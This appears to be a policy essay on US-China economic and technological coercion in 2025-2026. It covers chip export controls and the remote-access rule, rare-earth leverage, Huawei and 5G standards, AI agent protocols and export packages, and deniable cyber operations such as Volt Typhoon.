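On August 5 China responded to the American telecoms regulator's restrictions on Chinese companies. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) lists tighter export controls on drones and their parts, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and penalties on six American entities. The Commerce Ministry called these steps "overall restrained" and threatened more if new restrictions followed.

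Both governments still wanted the truce. On September 23, as Xi arrived in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had extended it from November 10 to January 10, 2027. He said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The two governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports. On November 9, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

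### The remote-access rule

US law restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia to get access to such chips.

The Commerce Department's new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out the main terms:

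- Anyone who ships advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that the data center will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- Computing is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across data centers that work as one.
- Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above that level must get a license within 90 days.
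- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license too, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.

Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which score the same, so the threshold is less than half the size of that cluster. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model, but not enough to train a leading one in the usual way. It might try to spread the training over several unconnected data centers, but this is difficult for a single large model.

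The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen this happen before. The Treasury also leads the trade talks with China, so the officials who negotiated the truce presumably expected it to survive the rule.

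China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. A week later, though, the ministry extended another concession by keeping China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States suspended until January 27, 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

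### Shenzhen and Congress

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a hug, but no settlement over chips. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the talks did not change tariffs. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits, while Xi's position had improved.

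Congress is now trying to limit what Trump can trade away. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defense bill, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes three of them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
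- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules.

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text. China has objected to them since July, when Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that they had been added to the bill. If they pass before January 10, Congress will have tightened the controls just before China has to decide whether to renew the truce.

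### How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked and China about 15 percent. Its data cover only part of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide theirs.

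Domestic chips have not filled the gap. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output had about 5 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and forecast a fall to 2 percent by 2027. TSMC provided part of Huawei's early supply, making more than two million chip components for it through a front company before stopping in 2024. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, but this uses far more electricity.

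Smuggling has helped China too. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3, 2026, that computers containing Nvidia chips are reaching China illegally. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into rerouted chips and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies.

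The gap between the best American and Chinese models is smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best publicly available American ones. They are probably further behind the strongest models inside American laboratories, but outsiders can't measure that gap.

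A short calculation shows how a large shortage of chips can produce a small delay. Suppose that leading developers use four times as much computing each year to train their best models, and that better methods make each unit of computing three times as useful. Effective computing then grows twelvefold a year. If a rival knows the same methods but has a fraction 1/k of the leader's computing, and effective computing grows by a factor g each year, its delay in years is

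ln k / ln g.

With k at 5 and g at 12, the delay is about 0.65 years, or eight months. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate, but partly by luck, since a country's total computing power isn't what one company uses to train one model. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, the same shortage would cause a delay of only about four months. The rival would be no closer in ability, because the leader would improve more each month. Measuring a lead in months can therefore make it look smaller as AI progress speeds up.

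We can't be sure how much of the seven-month gap comes from the controls. They began just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so there is no earlier period of similar competition to compare with. American companies also spend far more, and Chinese ones can narrow the gap by training on the output of American models. The best evidence that the controls matter comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* in November 2026 that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

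On balance, the controls have probably delayed China's AI progress by some months. That is a success for denial, but it falls well short of Sullivan's goal.

### What either side has changed under pressure

There is much less evidence of successful compellence. Almost every concession since 2025 has reversed a measure only weeks or months old, such as the 145 percent tariff, the ban on design software or the October rare-earth controls. Neither China nor the United States has changed a policy that it cared about before the dispute began. China still subsidizes its chip industry, builds up its armed forces and treats AI as a national priority, and the United States still withholds its best chips.

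The H200 decision is a possible exception because it relaxed limits that dated from 2023, but it is poor evidence of Chinese coercion. China had not clearly demanded the change, and its officials were slow to accept the chips. Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, and some of Trump's advisers believed that Chinese companies would stay dependent on American technology if they could keep buying it.

Within these limits, China has done better than its position in AI would suggest. It won the suspension of a rule that was already hurting its companies, mostly in return for holding back measures it had only threatened. The United States got soybean orders and regained the supply of magnets it had before April 2025.

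Washington also faces a conflict between using chip controls for denial and using them for compellence. It can withhold chips to slow Chinese AI or offer them in exchange for something else, but each chip it trades away weakens the denial. Once Lutnick tied the H20 to magnets, China had reason to think other controls were negotiable. The bills in Congress would make denial more dependable by excluding some of the controls from negotiation. China faces less of a conflict because it has little interest in keeping magnets from American car makers except as leverage.

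### Whether the controls are worth their cost

Supporters of the controls focus on computing power because it is the one ingredient of AI that governments can count and stop at a border. Algorithms leak and engineers change jobs, but a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to smuggle or hide. Computing power also matters after a model is finished, because a country with five times the chips can run five times as many copies of an equally good model to write software, look for security flaws or do AI research. If AI does more of that research each year, a shortage of chips could slow China more in the future than it has so far. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a simpler case in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying the remote-access rule would help protect the American lead.

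Opponents argue that the controls gave China's chip industry the customers it had always lacked. Before 2022 Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were better and came with familiar software. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He had an interest in getting the controls lifted, but the share clearly fell. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from weaker chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for one.

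However, China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan called for it to make most of its own chips within a decade. The controls may have sped up this effort.

The value of the controls therefore depends largely on when AI matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that China would make its own advanced chips by 2030 with the controls and by 2035 without them. The controls would then deny China advanced chips until 2030, but the United States would lose the power to cut off its supply between 2030 and 2035. That trade-off helps the United States if the largest gains from AI come before 2030 and hurts it if they come just after. AI has advanced so quickly in 2026 that early dates for those gains look more plausible than they did when the Biden administration wrote the first rules, which favors using the controls now over trading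 them away for soybean purchases.

Restricting rare earth exports can also push buyers to find other suppliers. In 2010 China held back shipments to Japan during a dispute over islands, and Japan responded by financing an Australian producer and cutting its dependence on China from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. New refineries and magnet plants will take years to replace Chinese supplies, especially of dysprosium and terbium. AI might shorten that time by helping engineers design motors that need less of either. An AI leader that replaced these supplies before its rival learned to make advanced chips would be much freer to press that rival than Washington was to press China in October 2025.

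### No nuclear threats so far

Neither government appears to have publicly linked the chip or rare-earth controls to the risk of nuclear war, although nuclear weapons have come up around their leaders' meetings. Minutes before he met Xi in Busan, Trump announced that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons, but he gave other countries' testing as the reason. He, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account of the two leaders' meeting that day, refers repeatedly to "strategic stability". Specialists normally use that phrase for the nuclear balance, but Xi applied it to the whole US-China relationship.

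In July 2024 China broke off nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It took no such step over the chip controls, which had by then been in force for almost two years.

This silence is only modest evidence that China would never raise nuclear risk over technology, because China had an effective economic response that cost it little. A rival with nothing like rare earths might be more tempted to do so, although Russia, which had fewer ways to retaliate, has not used nuclear weapons over its loss of Western chips. Whether losing the AI race would threaten a vital interest is a separate question.

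The chip controls also depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips they keep from China. A blockade of the island would cut off the US supply of these chips too, and turn a dispute over exports into one over territory that Beijing says it would fight for.

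## Huawei, 5G and the power to set technical standards

Chip controls and rare-earth licenses work by cutting off supplies. A state can also gain leverage if other countries build their networks to its design, and the dispute over the Chinese telecoms company Huawei shows how useful that leverage is.

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together. Because phone and equipment makers follow the 5G standard, a Korean phone can connect to a Finnish base station on a British network. Several kinds of organization write standards:

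- **3GPP**, a partnership of seven regional bodies, writes the standards for mobile networks. Most participants are companies, whose engineers usually decide by consensus.
- **The International Telecommunication Union (ITU)**, a UN agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and publishes telecoms standards. Its members are governments, though companies can take part.
- **ISO and IEC** cover most other fields, including AI. Each country sends one national body.
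- **Industry groups** include the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols.

Most of these standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, so winning a vote on a standard achieves little if nobody builds products that follow it.

### How standards give power

Royalties are the most visible reward for setting standards, and they are profitable, but they are a weak tool of coercion. A standard-essential patent covers an invention that anyone following the standard must use. In 2021 Huawei said it would charge at most $2.50 for each 5G phone. If makers paid that on all of the roughly 1.2 billion smartphones sold in a year, Huawei would collect $3 billion, less than 0.02 percent of China's GDP. Owners of these patents also normally promise to license them on fair and non-discriminatory terms, so they can't easily withhold them from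 a rival.

Switching costs and network effects matter more. A standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and more expensive to leave as they buy equipment and train staff. Many operators with Huawei's 4G equipment wanted its 5G equipment too, because the two had to work together.

Control over updates and access gives the strongest leverage. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its export blacklist, and Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the open-source part of Android, but few foreign customers wanted a phone without Google's app store, and Huawei's phone sales abroad collapsed.

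### Agreeing on one standard and fighting over which

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that in global communications, states mostly disagree about which point on the "Pareto frontier" to choose. The frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. States want a common standard, but each wants its own to be the one adopted. Krasner therefore thought it was wrong to focus here on why states fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, as many theories of international cooperation do.

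A simple game shows the problem. Suppose the world market has 10 units, and an AI leader and its rival each control five. Each side gets one point for every unit that uses the same standard it does, because its companies can sell there without redesigning their products. If both sides use one standard, the side that designed it also takes 2 points from the other in royalties and other advantages.

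| | Rival uses the leader's standard | Rival uses its own standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader uses its own standard** | Leader 12, rival 8 | Leader 5, rival 5 |
| **Leader uses the rival's standard** | Leader 5, rival 5 | Leader 8, rival 12 |

Both sides get at least 8 under either common standard, so both prefer a common standard to a split. But each gains 4 more if the other gives way, and when their markets are equal, the payoffs don't determine which side will.

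Now suppose the leader and its allies control 8 units of the market and the rival only 2. A split gives the leader 8, the same as accepting the rival's standard, so the leader can credibly refuse to compromise. The rival gets 2 from a split and 8 from accepting the leader's standard, so it should accept.

A large market helps an AI leader set technical standards, but a lead in AI doesn't guarantee a large market. Krasner found that states formed common rules for radio frequencies and telecoms, where they needed one another, but not for radio broadcasting and satellite imaging, where strong states could act without anyone's consent. An AI leader can train a powerful model alone, but it can't make its protocols a world standard unless other countries use them.

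### Huawei's part in 5G

According to the data firm IPlytics, by early 2021 Huawei held about 15 percent of the patent families declared essential to 5G, more than any other company. That probably overstates its share of the important inventions, because companies declare their own patents essential and nobody checks most of the claims. Huawei also sold close to 30 percent of the world's telecoms equipment.

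Huawei won this position partly through bargains of the kind Krasner described. In 2016, 3GPP had to choose error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged signal. Qualcomm, the American chip designer, and other companies backed one family of codes, while Huawei backed another, called polar codes. 3GPP chose the codes Qualcomm backed for the channels that carry data and polar codes for the channels that control the connection. 5G phones therefore use polar codes even in countries that have banned Huawei's equipment.

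Washington's restrictions haven't stopped Huawei from profiting from its patents either. Huawei first paid Qualcomm for a license in 2001, when it was building on other companies' standards, according to *Qualcomm signs its first 5G patent deal with Huawei* (TechSpot, 2026). In October 2026 the two companies agreed to license each other's patents in 5G, computing, AI and networking. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's American patents if regulators approve, according to the announcement, *Huawei and Qualcomm Announce Broad Patent License Agreement* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026).

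### The campaign against Huawei's equipment

American officials feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their networks. Australia acted on similar fears in 2018, and from 2019 the United States pressed its other allies to do the same. Its ambassador in Berlin warned that Washington might share less intelligence with Germany if Huawei helped to build German 5G networks. In 2020 the State Department launched the Clean Network, a group of countries and companies that promised to avoid Chinese suppliers.

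| Country | Decision | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Barred Huawei from 5G in August 2018 | One company abandoned its plan for a new mobile network |
| United States | Told subsidized carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment | About $5 billion, mostly for small rural carriers |
| Britain | Ordered removal from 5G by the end of 2027 | Up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years, by the government's estimate |
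| Sweden | Barred Huawei from 5G in October 2020 | Ericsson, its national champion, lost most of its share of new 5G contracts in China |
| Canada | Banned Huawei from 5G in May 2022 | Operators received no compensation |
| Germany | Agreed in 2024 on removal from core networks by the end of 2026 | Operators must also replace some control software by 2029 |

Britain is the most revealing case because American chip controls changed its policy after persuasion had failed. In January 2020 it rejected American appeals and let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. It reversed that decision in July, after the new controls had made Huawei's future supplies unreliable.

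Many countries in Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Southeast Asia kept buying from Huawei, which still had about 30 percent of the world telecom equipment market in 2024. The American campaign against Huawei split the market mainly between US allies and other countries, and even among allies it was only partly successful. By June 2023, only 10 of the 27 EU countries had used their powers to restrict Chinese suppliers.

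The European Commission proposed a compulsory phase-out within 36 months in January 2026. EU governments want a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. Seven operators commissioned a study of the cost from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body. Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors* reports that the study's central estimate was €35 billion, or about €78 for each EU resident. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, says the study's upper figure is about three times what the Commission had suggested. The operators want to avoid the expense, so their estimate is probably somewhat too high.

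China has so far responded to the European plans mostly with statements. In November its Commerce Ministry expressed "serious concern" and called for fair treatment, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026).

### How the blacklist silenced American engineers

The Entity List also weakened the United States inside the organizations that write standards. Faegre Drinker (2020), a law firm, explains that the license requirement for Huawei also covered American technology shared at standards meetings. Huawei's engineers attended nearly all the important meetings, so an American engineer who answered a technical question there might be making an illegal export. Some companies told their staff to say less or stay away, while Huawei could keep making proposals.

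In June 2020 the Commerce Department let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei to develop standards. *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei*, a law-firm briefing, says the department was responding to requests from across the private sector. The department said it wanted Americans to contribute "despite Huawei's pervasive participation in standards-development organizations", as Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies to Huawei* reports. In 2022 the department widened the exemption, calling American involvement a national security and economic imperative, according to a briefing on JD Supra.

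Washington had damaged its own influence for more than a year by treating work on technical standards as another kind of export. A state cannot easily withhold its technology from a rival while persuading that rival to build on it.

### New IP, a standard that governments couldn't impose

China ran into a different limit at the ITU. In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's industry ministry (MIIT) submitted *New IP, Shaping Future Network*. They wanted the ITU to start work on a replacement for the Internet Protocol, the rules for addressing and delivering data online. They said future services such as remote surgery and holographic calls would need it.

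The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the open internet, objected that the new addresses would not be compatible with existing ones and could split the internet into disconnected networks. It also pointed out that the goal of extremely short delays anywhere in the world conflicted with physics, since light travels only about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Critics also feared that moving the work from the IETF to the ITU would give governments more control over the internet.

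European telecoms operators also opposed the plan. Their trade association, ETNO, warned that it might force them to replace networks before recovering their cost. Six years later, operators made much the same complaint about removing Huawei's equipment. Both times they were protecting networks they had already installed, regardless of which government wanted the change.

In December 2020 two ITU study groups refused to take up New IP. Its supporters then split the idea into smaller proposals under other names, and the DNS Research Federation's *Standards* found that they were still submitting these in July 2022. The tactic resembles Schelling's salami slicing, but even if the ITU had approved a standard, operators would have had to be willing to build it.

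### Protocols for AI agents

The closest AI equivalent of 5G may be the protocols that AI agents use to work with other software. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects a model to tools and data, in November 2024. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another, in April 2025. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) treats both as central to the technology, along with a third protocol called ARD. Anthropic and Google have since given their protocols to the Linux Foundation, which manages open software projects, so neither company can charge for them or shut a competitor out.

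China published its own standard for connecting agents in June 2026. Its seven parts cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, cooperate and use outside tools, according to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026). It may differ from the American protocols mainly in the role of the state. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the market regulator wants a single identity system for all agents. Whoever ran that system's registry could trace an agent's work or refuse to recognize the agent, which would be a much stronger power than collecting royalties.

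The United States and China haven't separated completely. In October the Linux Foundation's group for agent software took in projects from both OpenAI and Alibaba, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

### American packages and Chinese open models

The US government is trying to get other countries to adopt American AI as a complete package. In April 2026 it invited companies to form groups that would sell chips, data systems, models, security and applications together. *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) quotes an official as saying the aim was global infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

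At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run (GPPi, *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe*, 2026). The department received 78 applications and named the first 33 groups in November. Those groups get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

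Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, hopes that such sales could decide the AI race through spheres of influence instead of war, if the United States acts while China is still short of chips. GPPi, a Berlin think tank, thinks Washington might use the packages as leverage, for example by offering restricted technology only to countries that buy the full American package. But it notes that similar pressure over 5G had mixed results. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the program could end up approving deals companies would have made anyway.

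Chinese AI companies compete on price and openness. DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens (pieces of text) for its V4 Pro model this autumn, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to People's Daily Online. The American model may be worth the higher price for hard tasks, but many buyers don't need it. In October the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but that same month Amazon's cloud service began offering a model from Zhipu, another Chinese company.

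Open weights also reassure buyers who worry about losing access. DeepSeek can stop releasing new versions, but it can't disable one that a ministry in Jakarta is running on its own computers. Washington reminded foreign customers of the risk in 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) argues that the American export program's success may depend on meeting the demand for national control. But China has little to threaten buyers with if it can't withdraw the models they use.

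The two governments also disagree about who should write rules for AI. In July Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States has little reason to want a vote on standards if it expects its companies to set them by selling the best products, while China can hope that calling for shared rules will win support from countries that feel left out.

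### When a rival would build its own system

The earlier game left out the risk that the leader would later cut the rival off. Suppose the rival would lose 10 points if that happened, and estimates the probability at p. Accepting the leader's standard is then worth 8 − 10p to the rival. With half the world market, the rival gets 5 from its own standard, so it should split off once p exceeds 30 percent. With a fifth of the market, it gets only 2 and should tolerate a risk of up to 60 percent.

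Better technology also gives a rival a reason to stay in the leader's system. If using that system were worth another 4 points, the rival with half the market would stay until the risk reached 70 percent. But the leader can't use its technology to dictate standards to a rival it refuses to supply. The United States withholds its best chips from China, and leading American developers don't offer their models there, so China has a strong reason to build its own system.

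China has built alternatives to foreign technology before, at considerable cost. It developed its own 3G mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, and had China Mobile adopt it in 2009. Few foreign companies made phones for it and China Mobile soon moved on to 4G, but Chinese companies gained experience and patents that helped them shape later standards. In 2020, China also completed BeiDou, its alternative to the American GPS navigation system. Most new phones can use both, so China ended its dependence on GPS without cutting itself off from it.

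An AI leader would have more power over smaller countries, which can't afford a separate system and must choose between suppliers. Their best protection is having two suppliers to choose from. If the rival's AI fell too far behind to be a real alternative, the leader could ask much more of them.

### Far from war and slow to undo

No nuclear state has suggested that it might use nuclear weapons over a technical standard. One reason is that a rival has little to gain by risking war, since in the game the side that loses the argument still gets 8 points, more than it would from a split. There is also rarely a single act that a rival could treat as an attack, because hundreds of companies and ministries make separate purchases over several years, most of them willingly. China's harshest retaliation in the Huawei dispute fell far short of military force, and it was a response to an arrest rather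 than to a decision about standards. After Canada arrested the company's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at America's request in December 2018, China detained two Canadians and held them for more than 1,000 days.

The same gradual process makes the result hard to reverse. Britain gave its operators seven years to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks that had barely begun to operate. A rival that recognizes its dependence late would have to pay for similar replacements across its whole economy, and threatening war wouldn't make the new equipment arrive sooner.

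AI may be easier to switch than 5G in some respects. An agent protocol is only software, and AI that writes code can cheaply produce a translator between two protocols. Data centers, like phone masts, are harder to switch. A country that bought a full American package and then changed its mind would have to replace the chips, move its data and retest every service that depended on them.

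## Cyber intrusions and deniable operations: pressure that hides its author

Everyone knew who was behind the chip rules and the withheld magnets. A state can also press a rival in the gray zone, through hostile acts short of open war that are often hidden or deniable. Its hackers might shut down a port, or its agents might burn a warehouse, while the government denies knowing about it. This could suit an AI leader facing a nuclear rival, because a rival that isn't sure who attacked it will find it harder to justify raising the risk of war, though it will also find it harder to give in.

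### What a hidden threat leaves out

For a threat to coerce, the target has to know who is acting, what they want and what would end the harm. A deniable attack hides at least who is acting. Suppose a rival's power grid fails twice in a week when the country is negotiating over foreign inspectors in its data centers. Its officials may suspect the AI leader, but the cause could also be worn-out equipment, criminals or another country. Even if they are sure who did it, they may not know whether the attack was about the inspectors.

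Let h be the further harm the rival expects from such attacks, v the value of what it would give up, and q the amount by which giving it up raises the chance that the attacks stop. The rival should concede only if

q × h > v.

If h is 10 and v is 6, the rival should obey a public ultimatum with a q of 0.9, because it saves 9 by giving up 6. If the attacker denies responsibility and q falls to 0.5, conceding saves only 5, so the rival should refuse, even though the attack would do the same damage.

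Secrecy is much less of a problem when a state wants to deny a target some capability or seize its territory, because neither requires the target's agreement. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges without any message to Iran. In 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea while Vladimir Putin denied that they were his. He admitted in April that they were, when Russia already held the peninsula.

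### Hints, private claims and half-believed denials

In *Covert Communication* (2017), the political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued that even a secret operation can show resolve to the governments that detect it. Arming a guerrilla force costs money and risks retaliation, so a state that does it shows how much it cares about the outcome, even if the public never finds out.

An attacker can also choose to claim responsibility. Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argued in *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018) that states are most likely to claim a cyber operation when they want to coerce someone, and that they will usually do so in private. The target then knows whom to deal with, but neither government has to defend its position to voters.

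Governments sometimes hint at a cyber operation without officially acknowledging it. In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid. The newspaper said national security officials had raised no objection to publication, which suggests that they wanted Moscow to know. President Trump called the story untrue.

A denial can be useful even if nobody quite believes it. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War. American intelligence knew, but Washington kept quiet because public anger might have forced it to widen the war. If Moscow had boasted about its pilots, both governments would have found it harder to hold back.

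These replies solve part of the problem. A target with good intelligence can often work out who attacked it, and the attacker can state its demand privately. But the clearer the attacker's identity and demand become, the better the target's grounds for retaliating. A hint is also a poor way to promise that the attacks will stop, since a government can't easily guarantee an end to something it denies doing.

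### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft announced that a Chinese state-backed hacking group, which it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States, including in Guam, a Pacific island whose bases American forces would use in a war over Taiwan. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The hackers relied mostly on administrative tools already installed on the networks, so they left little malicious software to find. They are not known to have shut anything down.

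Officials doubted that the hackers were mainly spying, because a water utility holds few secrets worth years of effort. They concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or a war. Blackouts and jammed ports could slow American troops on their way to Taiwan, a form of military denial that works best if nobody finds the hackers beforehand. The prospect of blackouts could also make an American president hesitate to intervene, but only if the president knows about the threat. Washington helped make that threat known by telling Americans what China could do, while Beijing denied everything.

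China may have gone further in private. In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had complained about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. Wang Lei, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, replied with indirect remarks linking the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans took as an acknowledgment and a warning. This is close to the private claim that Poznansky and Perkoski describe, though it depends on how the Americans interpreted an ambiguous statement. In public, China has called Volt Typhoon an invention of American intelligence.

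There is little sign that the intrusions changed American policy on Taiwan. A year after the Geneva meeting, the Trump administration approved about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, a record. The government responded to the intrusions mainly by removing the hackers from the equipment they were using and telling infrastructure companies to improve their security. A National Security Agency official said in July 2025 that the campaign had failed to stay hidden, but she had some incentive to sound upbeat, and nobody can be sure of having found every foothold.

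But the warning was about a war that has not happened, so peacetime arms sales don't show whether a president would hesitate in a crisis. Washington did hold back over a different Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, which spied on American phone companies. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over it to protect the trade truce. If so, Washington held back because of China's leverage over rare earths, not because of the hacking itself.

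### The record of cyber coercion

The best-known count of how often cyber operations win concessions is in *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. Of the 192 cyber operations between rival states in their data for 2000 to 2014, only 11, just under 6 percent, won a concession. They argue that cyber operations work mainly by adding to other kinds of pressure.

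That is far below the 34 percent success rate that Hufbauer and his colleagues found for sanctions, but the comparison is biased against cyber operations. Sanctions normally come with a demand, while many of the 192 operations were espionage, which usually works better if the target never notices. If half of the 192 sought no concession, the success rate for the rest would still be low, at about 11 percent.

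Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explained in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017) that a threat has to be specific to be believable. But a government that says which power station it can switch off tells the owners where to look for the flaw, and once they fix it, the threat is gone. A bomber can be flown in a parade without becoming less dangerous.

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang et al., 2026) gives further reasons. An attack that works today may fail tomorrow because of a software update, and most of the damage is temporary. Hackers also face what the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma, in which gaining speed, intensity or control over the effects usually means losing some of the others. Russia's cyberattacks at the start of its 2022 invasion, for instance, did limited damage to Ukraine's communications and energy networks, and Ukraine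 recovered quickly.

Bahrami and colleagues think Israel has done better against Iran. They attribute to it a series of attacks that a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed at the time:

| Date | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Gas stations | About 80 percent of more than 4,300 stations disabled |
| June 2022 | Khuzestan steel mill | A spill of molten steel and a fire |
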